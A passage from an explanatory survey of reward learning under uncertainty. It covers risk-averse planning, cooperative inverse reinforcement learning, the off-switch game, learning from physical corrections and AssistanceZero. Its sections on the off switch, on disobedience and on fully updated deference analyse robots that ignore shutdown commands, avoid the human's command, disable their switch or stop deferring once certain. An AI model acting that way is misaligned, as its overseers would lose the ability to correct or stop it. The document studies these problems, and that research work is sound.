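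The litter result is harder to interpret. The mean reward valued white ground and litter about equally, and the robot trained on it wandered around the white area. But the litter lies on white ground, so the best policy for the mean reward would collect it too, and training probably did not find that policy. PG-BROIL's belief included rewards with a negative weight on white ground, under which wandering scores badly, which may have pushed the search towards litter. In another comparison in the paper, PG-BROIL collected slightly more litter but spent 2.0 steps in the border, compared with 0.1.

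These beliefs also contained few samples. The litter experiment used 20, so at α = 0.95 the tail was a single reward function, and the objective mixed the mean return with the return under the worst sample. The experiment therefore can't show whether averaging over a tail works better than planning for the worst case.

### Who chooses λ and α

Brown and colleagues let the user choose the amount of caution. Javed and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the best one for two of their tasks, 0.8 for litter and 0.3 for Boxing. Choosing λ this way requires measuring performance under the true reward, which a robot in someone's home can't do. Javed and colleagues used 0.15 for the arm, so a value that works well on one task may not suit another.

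The effects of the two settings also overlap. In the example with ten rewards, taking the worst fifth of the belief instead of the worst tenth raises the short route's CVaR to −7, and the choice switches at λ = 3/4. Taking the worst half raises it to −4, and no value of λ makes the long route better. Javed and colleagues similarly found that λ had little or no effect when α was 0.8 or below. Computing the policies for many values of λ and plotting their mean returns against their CVaRs, as Brown and colleagues did, lets the owner see how much mean return each amount of caution gives up, provided that the belief is right.

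### Rewards missing from the belief

If the robot's samples don't include the reward under which the short route returns −12, it takes that route even with λ = 0. A set of 20 samples will omit a reward of probability 1 per cent about 82 per cent of the time. A set of 2,000 will nearly always include it, but no set will include a reward that has zero probability under the prior. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

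Some methods rely less on the belief's exact probabilities. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) describes a planner that balances the mean against VaR and also allows for errors in the belief, which BROIL takes as given. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, drop the probabilities and plan for the worst reward consistent with the feedback. Their method gives a far-fetched reward as much influence as a plausible one, and it still fails if the designer's family of rewards leaves out the true one.

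Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, show that the outcome depends heavily on the belief and on what the robot averages over. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards for labelling handwritten digits: 1 for the right label, 0 for a wrong one, and always 0.25 for an extra action that can be thought of as asking for help. They measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The planner repeatedly drew N networks and improved the policy on the k that gave it the lowest scores, which approximates CVaR over the worst k/N of the belief. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) later applied the same planner to robots that may never see the reward in some states.

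The researchers then showed the system pictures of clothing. A policy based on one network asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time. With k = 1 and N = 20, the cautious policy asked 89 per cent of the time when it planned for each picture separately, but only 29 per cent when it planned for all 10,000 together. Planning for them together meant averaging each network's score over all the pictures, so good results on some could offset bad results on others. BROIL averages over starting states in the same way, so it can accept a terrible outcome from a rare starting state. When the cautious policy planned separately for each picture of a letter, it asked for help 68 per cent of the time. The letters on which it didn't ask included o and s, which look like digits.

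### Caution about rewards and caution about chance

Mohammedalamen and colleagues distinguish not knowing which number a die will show from not knowing whether the die is fair. BROIL is cautious only about the second kind of uncertainty, and only when it concerns the reward. Suppose the robot knows its reward exactly, but the short route crosses a drawbridge that is up on one trip in ten. The route returns −2 when the bridge is down and −12 when it is up. These are the same returns and probabilities as before, but now the expected return is −3 under every reward in the belief, so the CVaR is also −3. BROIL therefore takes the short route for every λ, including values at which it avoided the same odds when they came from doubt about the reward.

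RAIL has the opposite weakness, because it guards against unlucky trajectories under one learned reward but doesn't account for uncertainty about that reward. Its poor result with the litter robot is weak evidence of how well guarding against unlucky trajectories works, since the robot's movements in that task had no random element. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a belief about the transition rule as well as the reward, so it covers a robot that doesn't know how often the bridge is up.

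The coin toss between the two shortcuts has the same limitation. It raised the CVaR from −12 to −7, but on any single trip the probability of a return of −12 is still one in ten. The owner benefits only if the robot makes many trips and tosses the coin again each time.

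## A game in which only the human knows the reward

BROIL and the other planners above act on a belief that stays the same while the robot works. But if the owner is still there, the robot can keep learning from her, and she can act in ways that make θ easier to infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot.

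"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" makes two objections to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). First, a robot that watches its owner and adopts her reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself, when it should help her get coffee. Second, IRL assumes that she acts as she would if nobody were watching, but making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach coffee-making. She would teach the robot more by also showing it where she keeps the spare coffee, and it would learn more if it could ask what the steam button does.

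### Two players and one reward

The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a transition rule that depends on both players' actions. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, the two actions and the parameters θ. At the start, θ and the initial state are drawn from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees θ. Both players see the state and each other's actions throughout the game, and both receive the same reward. The human therefore has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn, although the game does not directly reward teaching or learning. Later papers call such games assistance games.

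A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. When two players see different things, finding the best pair is usually extremely hard, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. It is easier here because θ is the only thing the human sees and the robot doesn't. The two players can be treated as taking instructions from a coordinator who sees what the robot sees. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for the actual θ. Because the coordinator knows the rule, the human's action is evidence about θ.

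The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision process in which part of the state is hidden, in this case θ. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

This solution assumes that the players can agree on the rules beforehand. If two sets of rules are equally good, a real owner and her robot may follow different ones, a problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left to future work. The number of rules also grows quickly. With four human actions and six possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 4⁶ = 4,096 rules at every step.

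### Paperclips and staples

Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to the robot's owner and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She first makes either two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches, then makes either 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

If the robot ignores the human, its expected value of θ is ½. Ninety items of one kind are then worth 45 on average, while 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is, so the robot makes 50 of each.

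Now suppose she makes two staples when θ is in the lowest third of its range, one of each item when it is in the middle third, and two paperclips when it is in the highest third. If she makes two staples, the robot's mean for θ falls to 1/6. Because the robot will learn nothing more about θ, it can choose using the mean reward alone, and 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75. By symmetry, it also earns 75 after two paperclips. After one of each, it earns 50. The average over the three cases is 66.7.

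An owner who considers only her own two items earns 2(1 − θ) from two staples, 1 from one of each, or 2θ from two paperclips. One of each never beats both alternatives, and it ties with them only at θ = 0.5. She therefore makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above, and the robot earns 67.5 on average. The robot learns only which half of the range θ is in, but it earns slightly more than with the split into thirds. Under that split, an owner with θ = 0.35 gets 50 of each from the robot, which is worth 50 to her, when 90 staples would be worth 58.5.

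She can do better still by anticipating the robot's response. A robot that expects her to consider only her own items takes one of each to mean that θ is exactly 0.5, and makes 50 of each. Counting the robot's items as well as her own, her three choices are now worth

92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ.

One of each is the best choice when 51 exceeds both other values, which happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, this choice lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's items from 45.9 to 50. The robot's response is still best when she chooses this way, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

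| When she makes one of each | Robot's average reward | Both players' average reward |
|---|---|---|
| θ in the middle third | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Only at θ = 0.5 | 67.5 | 69.0 |
| θ between 41/92 and 51/92 | 67.8 | 69.3 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that expert behaviour isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects expert behaviour. The gain from teaching is small here because it changes her choice for only 11 per cent of the possible values of θ. A robot that knew θ exactly would also earn 67.8, to one decimal place, because it can make only three things.

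### Demonstrations that teach

Working out the best demonstration exactly is impractical in larger problems. For a linear reward and a robot that matches feature counts, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an approximation. The human chooses the trajectory ξ that maximises

θ·φ(ξ) − η‖μ_θ − φ(ξ)‖²,

where μ_θ is the vector of feature counts that the robot would expect from someone with her θ. The first term is her own reward, and the second penalises a demonstration that would suggest a different θ. The number η sets how much reward she gives up to teach.

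The paper's experiment uses a grid world where the reward is a weighted sum of smooth bumps at known positions. A simulated human steers for the first half of the time, and the robot then starts from a random cell and acts alone. The robot infers the weights, θ, with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In the paper's illustration, an expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is but little else. A teacher visits both areas of high reward, and the robot's estimate comes much closer to the true reward.

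The main experiment used 500 sampled values of θ, with 3 or 10 features. Teaching led to lower regret than expert behaviour, and to estimates closer to the truth on two other measures. All three differences were highly significant. The advantage on the latter two measures was larger with 3 features, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that teaching is easier in that case.

A follow-up varied the rationality coefficient β that the robot assumed, and regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it assumes perfect behaviour, many different rewards would produce the same path, so the teacher cannot show the robot which one is correct. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret her, and few real users would know this.

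### The off switch

The owner may also want to switch the robot off. A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the robot's uncertainty about θ would change that incentive.

The robot has a plan whose value to the owner is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can carry out the plan at once, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the plan and wait. An owner who always chooses well lets it continue when U is positive and switches it off when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting is

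Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign.

Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 8, because the owner stops the plan whenever it would do harm. If the probability of harm is only 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the gain from waiting falls from 4 to 0.2, and it reaches zero when the plan is certain to be harmless.

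The robot gains from waiting only if her decision is related to U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never be worth more than the better of the other two options. Her decision gives the robot information about U before the plan goes ahead, so the robot can no longer choose by the mean reward alone.

If she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting in the first example is worth 8 − 12ε, so the robot should still wait as long as she errs less than a third of the time. When the probability of harm is 0.01, it should wait only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not have an off switch for the child to use.

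They also analyse a Boltzmann-rational owner, who lets the plan continue with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ,

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |m| P(correction).

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how strongly her decision depends on U. A correction is any decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is the loss the robot would expect if the corrections were random. The table gives the gain from waiting when the robot's plan has an expected value of 1.

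| Standard deviation of the belief | Owner always right | Owner with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

A designer could make the robot more willing to wait by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this increased Δ but reduced the value of the robot's work. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a very uncertain robot can't tell which one to propose.

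### When the robot should disobey

In the off-switch game, the owner only approves or stops a plan. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), she gives an order at every step, and the robot may follow or ignore it. If she sometimes orders the wrong thing, a robot that infers θ from all her orders so far can do better than one that simply obeys. With the right model, acting on the mean of its belief about θ never lowers the robot's expected reward compared with obeying. Its maximum gain is larger when her orders are more erratic, but it then takes longer to learn θ.

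This result depends on the robot having the right list of features. Simulated robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but eventually reached the greatest possible gain. When the list left out relevant features, the robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also found an advantage of point estimates. A robot that plans with the maximum-likelihood θ makes the same choices even if its value of β is wrong, because the error only rescales the estimate. The same error can change the choices of a robot that plans with the mean of its belief, because β determines how much weight the evidence gets relative to the prior. A maximum-likelihood robot also follows the first order it receives if some θ would make that order the best one and the limit on the size of θ is large enough.

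They turned this last property into a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each order, it estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have obeyed based on that estimate. With the right features, it should nearly always have obeyed. If it would often have disobeyed, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

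### A sign error

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a shutdown command should work even when the robot's model is badly wrong. In his example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

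The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. Her orders are evidence about θ, but the risky action looks better to the robot under both values of θ, so no amount of evidence can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, θ is 1 and the robot is faulty, and the result is −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average, more than the other cases can make up for. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot values being off at 0 and the risky action at 2 or 54.

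Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average reward of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where she can give the command, it will. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the command lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding it raises the reward even slightly.

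The test for missing features would not catch every such fault. Suppose the robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The robot would predict the human's orders perfectly and pass the test, but then do the wrong thing indefinitely. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every command to shut down.

The off-switch theorem still holds, since it assumes that the robot's belief is correct, but Carey argues that people need an off switch most when that belief is wrong. He recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and that the rest of the system has no reason to remove. He thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within the cooperative game. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot in the game is certain to shut down when it should. These include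 the human never requesting a shutdown unnecessarily and the robot knowing everything she observes.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Even a robot with a correct model has a reason to wait only while its owner knows something the robot doesn't. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an uncertain AI may do better by learning its goal from people than by letting them switch it off. Once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a response by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Russell's group at Berkeley.

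In the off-switch game, if the plan is harmful with probability 0.2 and the owner errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 6.8 to the robot. If the robot could disable the switch, find out U in some other way without losing any reward, and then decide for itself, it would earn 8. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the owner's decision is the only source of information about U, but they acknowledge that other sources might give the robot a reason to disable the switch first.

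The objection has little force if the robot's family of possible rewards contains the right one, because a robot that knows θ then does what the owner wants, and her corrections could only make things worse. But the 2022 essay imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure only what that colour is. Such an AI could ask people sincere questions about colours and stop deferring once it had the answer. The objection is therefore strongest when combined with Carey's, because the robot may become certain of a θ that is the best available but still wrong.

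The game also assumes that θ never changes. If the owner's wishes kept changing, the owner would always know something the robot did not, and the robot would always have some reason to listen, provided its model allowed for such changes.

### Solving larger games

The main obstacle to solving the game in practice was the coordinator's list of rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to avoid it in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A standard way to solve a POMDP is to work backwards from the end, one step at a time, and each step is a Bellman update. Each plan the program evaluates for the robot specifies how the robot would respond to every human action. Because the human knows θ, the program can calculate her best action for each θ directly and ignore every other rule.

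If the human has A_H actions and the robot has A_R, the number of choices per step falls from A_H^|Θ| × A_R to A_R, where |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ. The method also allows for an imperfect human, since the program can replace her best action with Boltzmann probabilities or any other model in which her choices depend on the values of her actions.

Malik and colleagues tested the new method on a cooking task in which θ is the recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the task with six in 0.31 seconds.

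In the game's solutions, the human teaches the robot through ordinary work. Suppose a sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat, and a soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. The human then prepares tomato if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, although doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone. The robot infers from her pause that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomato if she had wanted soup. In tests with three ingredients, pairs that cooperated this way always made the right dish, while pairs using ordinary IRL failed up to half the time.

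Teaching also helped when the simulated human made mistakes. With four recipes, pairs made the right dish more than 90 per cent of the time if she taught, even when she was only Boltzmann-rational. If she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time when she was rational and about 40 per cent when she was Boltzmann-rational. It is less clear whether real people teach this way. Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs in a pilot study, which they call very preliminary.

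### Building houses in Minecraft

The cooking task has a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, based on the block-building video game Minecraft. The human sees the plan of a house, which is θ, but the assistant doesn't. They share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Placing or breaking a block correctly gives a reward of 1, and doing so incorrectly gives −1. The assistant can do some useful work, such as digging out the foundation, before it knows much about the house.

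Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human in advance and train the assistant to respond to it, which turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, and much of the shared reward came from the human's actions, so it was hard to tell which of its actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could give it a reason to stop the human from acting so it could do the work itself.

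AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. That search requires the reward and the next state, which here both depend on the hidden θ. A neural network therefore predicts the type of block that belongs at each position and the human's next action, and the search uses these predictions to simulate what might happen. An action that is 70 per cent likely to be correct has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The network's predictions change as the human builds, so they serve as an approximate belief about θ without a list of the possible houses.

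The table shows the results for 1,000 houses that the assistants had not seen in training, with a simulated human that imitates people. The last PPO version includes the changed reward and extra training to place the right blocks.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by human | House built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
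| PPO with changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off its search after training, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation while it is helping the human.

The choice of simulated human mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, nine of them with an expert helper. In ten minutes, people finished 80 per cent of a house on average. A simulated human trained to maximise reward with some randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, finished 99 per cent but predicted people's actions badly. One trained to copy people predicted them well but finished only 41 per cent, because its small errors accumulated. The researchers chose piKL, which combines the two approaches by searching for good actions among those a person would be likely to take.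 It finished 75 per cent and predicted people almost as well as the copying model.

With this simulated human, they compared AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation. The first predicts the human's next action and performs it when confident, much as autocomplete does for programmers. The second was trained further on the expert helper's actions. The human needed 245 block actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

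Sixteen people then each built the same house five times in a study. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the assistant trained on the expert's actions, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert, in varying order. The researchers didn't tell them which assistant they had. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also used significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone, although the sample was small and the test was one-sided.

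Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the other wrong blocks. It treated the correction as evidence about the whole house, just as the robot in the off-switch game treats a press of the switch as evidence about its plan.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would work out the task over several messages, and a second language model would judge whether it had succeeded. The assistant would then do better by asking a clarifying question whenever the answer was worth the extra turn. Because the assistant would learn to interpret the simulated user, its questions would help real people only to the extent that the simulated user answers as they would.

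## A robot arm that learns from pushes and questions

If a robot arm is carrying a person's coffee too high above the table, she can push the arm down. Most robots that work next to people treat such a push as a disturbance. With impedance control, for example, the arm behaves as if springs connected it to its planned path. It gives way when she pushes and returns to the path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the task is over. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that she would not have pushed if the robot's reward had been right, so the push is evidence about θ.

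### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues describe the task as a POMDP in which θ is hidden, but no solver can handle that problem in real time on a real arm. They therefore keep only a point estimate, θ̂, and have the robot plan as if it were about to learn θ. As a result, the robot never moves to gather information about θ.

The program first works out which trajectory the person wanted. It bends the planned trajectory ξ_R smoothly in the direction of her push, so that the points around the push move too, and calls the result ξ_H. Under the Boltzmann model, a correction is more likely if it gives a high reward for little effort:

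P(ξ_H | θ) ∝ exp(θ·φ(ξ_H) − c‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²),

where c sets the cost of effort. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate the normalizing constant using the planned trajectory, which the robot believes to be the best one. This leaves

P(ξ_H | θ) ≈ exp(θ·[φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)] − c‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

If the prior is a Gaussian with variance ρ around the current estimate, the most probable θ is

θ̂_new = θ̂ + ρ[φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)].

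The weights change by the difference in features between the corrected trajectory and the planned one. This update is Ziebart and colleagues' gradient, with the planned trajectory's features in place of the model's average features over all routes.

Suppose the features are the mug's height above the table and its distance from a laptop, each summed over ten points along the trajectory. The planned trajectory has totals of 6.0 and 4.0 metres, and the person's push changes them to 5.2 and 3.9. With ρ = 0.5, the weight on height falls from 0 to −0.4, and the robot replans with the mug lower. The weight on distance from the laptop also falls, from 1 to 0.95, although the person probably moved the arm closer to the laptop by accident.

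### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested this on a seven-joint JACO2 arm. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm as it carried a cup. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it held it too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each person did each task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that used impedance control and returned to its plan. The researchers chose the right behaviour for each task and showed it to the participants beforehand, because they could not have measured performance against each person's private wishes.

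With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's trajectories were closer to the desired ones. Participants also rated the robots on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Returns to its plan | Learns from pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
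| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences are highly significant and the last is not. The comparison shows that a robot should remember corrections, but not that the learning robot's method is the best way to learn from them, because the other robot could not learn at all. The learning robot's problem was also easy, because it was given the only two features that mattered in each task, one of which was always speed.

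### Tracking what the robot still doesn't know

A full belief would not have helped much here. With the approximation to the normalizing constant, each push multiplies the belief by the exponential of a linear function of θ. This shifts the centre of a Gaussian belief but leaves its width the same, however many pushes there are.

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, use a Kalman filter instead, a standard method for tracking something hidden through noisy measurements. They assume that the corrected trajectory has the feature counts of the best trajectory under the person's θ, plus Gaussian noise. For a single weight with variance v, the update is

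k = vh / (vh² + n),

θ̂_new = θ̂ + k[φ(ξ_H) − φ(ξ_R)],

v_new = (1 − kh)v,

where n is the variance of the noise, and h is how much the best trajectory's feature count changes when θ changes slightly. The full version uses matrices, and lets θ drift a little between corrections in case the person isn't sure what she wants. The first update is the same as before, except that the gain k replaces the fixed step ρ. If v, h and n all start at 1, the gain is 1/2 for the first correction and 1/3 for the second, and the variance falls to 1/2 and then 1/3. If the laptop is so far away that its weight makes no difference to the route, h is 0, and the robot learns nothing about that weight.

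The new variance doesn't depend on what the person does, so the robot can compute it before she touches the arm and choose the situation in which her correction will teach it most. In a simulation with a laptop and a table, the robot started between them when it was equally uncertain about both, and closer to the table when it was more uncertain about the table.

Once the corrections stop, the robot can use its remaining uncertainty about θ to plan cautiously. It considers its estimate of θ and the values one standard deviation away in each direction. Ideally, it would pick the trajectory whose lowest reward across these candidates is highest. Losey and O'Malley found this too hard to compute for an arm, so they reverse the order of the maximum and minimum. Their program finds the highest reward any trajectory can earn under each candidate, then plans for the candidate where that reward is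 lowest.

The reversed order can give a different answer. Suppose going left earns 5 under candidate A and −5 under B, going right earns −5 under A and 6 under B, and going down the middle earns 0 under both. The highest possible reward is 5 under A and 6 under B, so the robot plans for A, which has the lower maximum, and goes left, where it gets −5 if B is correct. True worst-case planning would take the middle, because the worst reward there is 0 and the worst on either side is −5.

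Losey and O'Malley tested the learning only on simulated users. These users moved just the worst point of each trajectory towards where they wanted it, which violates the filter's assumption about noise. The filter still learned faster than the fixed-step update, even though Losey and O'Malley matched the fixed step to the filter's average gain. Choosing the situations helped most when the robot already knew one weight well and was unsure of the other.

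### Pushes that no reward explains

A drawback of the formula for v_new is that, for the same h, a push that fits no value of θ narrows the belief as much as one that fits perfectly.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, and her push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot concludes that she wants it nearer the table. The paper's remedy is for the robot to estimate how efficiently her push lowered the arm. If she had wanted the arm lower, she could have pushed straight down, so a mostly sideways push suggests that she wanted something else.

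The program finds the smallest push u* that would have produced the same change in the features the robot knows, and compares it with her actual push u. The comparison gives an estimate of the rationality coefficient:

β̂ = d / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. As a simplified example, suppose a downward push of 3 units would have been enough. If she pushed 3 units down and 1 sideways, β̂ = 7/(2 × (10 − 9)) = 3.5. If she pushed 3 units down and 4 sideways, β̂ = 7/(2 × (25 − 9)) = 0.22.

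The robot uses β̂ to estimate the probability that she was correcting a feature it knows. The lower this probability, the less it changes the weights, and at zero it doesn't change them at all. To calibrate this step, Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting the arm's height, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then removed features from the robot's list and recomputed β̂ for the same pushes. β̂ was significantly higher when the list contained the feature the person had meant to correct. Pushes meant to correct missing features gave values close to zero, but still changed the known features enough to teach the robot something false.

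Another 12 people corrected the arm while it learned. In two of the four tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were asked to correct. Estimating β gave significantly lower regret than using a fixed β in those two tasks, and made no significant difference in the other two. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They did not find the robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

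*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to whole demonstrations, where the robot has time to compute a joint belief over 19 values of θ and nine values of β ranging from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people moved the arm from a cupboard to a table, and the robot's model had features for the table, the laptop and the arm's efficiency.

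When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β and the right θ. When they kept it away from their own bodies, the robot was not confident in any θ and β was low, as intended. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop.

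The opposite mistake occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The best path according to the robot's feature goes straight down and then stays just above the tabletop, but most people lowered the arm gradually. Each demonstration on its own therefore looked like a poor attempt, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the right θ. The method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose, because both produce a low β. A richer family of rewards makes a missing feature harder to detect, since some reward in the family is more likely to fit the person's behaviour by chance.

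### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects it is missing a feature can ask the person to teach it that feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the person does this with feature traces, which are movements of the arm along which the feature keeps decreasing. To teach distance from a laptop, she places the arm directly above it and guides the arm outwards until she is comfortable with the distance, then repeats this in other directions. She never has to give the feature a numerical value.

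A small neural network learns the feature from the order of the positions. For any two positions s and s′ on a trace, with s earlier, training increases

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to a feature instead of a reward. Training also pushes the starts of all traces towards one common feature value and the ends towards another. Each trace supplies a lot of data because every pair of positions on it is a comparison. Ten traces with 20 positions each give 1,900 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of starts or ends that should have equal values.

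The whole procedure, which the paper calls feature expansive reward learning, runs as follows:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot estimates β from the push.
2. If β is above a threshold, the robot skips to the last step.
3. Otherwise it asks for feature traces, trains a network on them, and adds the new feature with a weight of zero.
4. It goes back to the original push and updates θ, changing only the weight of the feature that the push changed most.

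The last step is based on an earlier finding that people can correct one feature at a time more easily than several at once. In the mug example, this step would have left the weight on distance from the laptop at 1.

One could instead train a neural network to compute the whole reward from the raw state. But from one demonstration that avoids a laptop, the network might just as easily learn that the person likes curved paths or an upright cup. Bobu and colleagues report that teaching the missing feature separately produced a reward that generalised better than one a network learned from the raw state and the known features. On the physical arm, the learned features closely resembled the intended ones.

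They also tried teaching every feature from scratch before any demonstrations. This usually did better than the raw-state network, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features. The novices used a simulated arm online because the pandemic prevented an in-person study, and this made their traces worse. The novices still taught useful features and found the method intuitive.

A person can easily give a trace that moves steadily away from an object, but "slow down near objects" is harder to demonstrate in a varied and informative way. The procedure also depends on the robot detecting that something is missing. In the case where avoiding the person looked like avoiding the laptop, β was high, so the robot would not have asked.

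### Choosing which trajectories to compare

The robot can also ask a question before anyone has to correct it, for example by showing the person two trajectories and asking which she prefers. Sadigh and colleagues (2017) applied this to a simulated car and chose each question to reduce the robot's uncertainty as much as possible. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues) describes this rule and a later one, based on information gain, that performed better.

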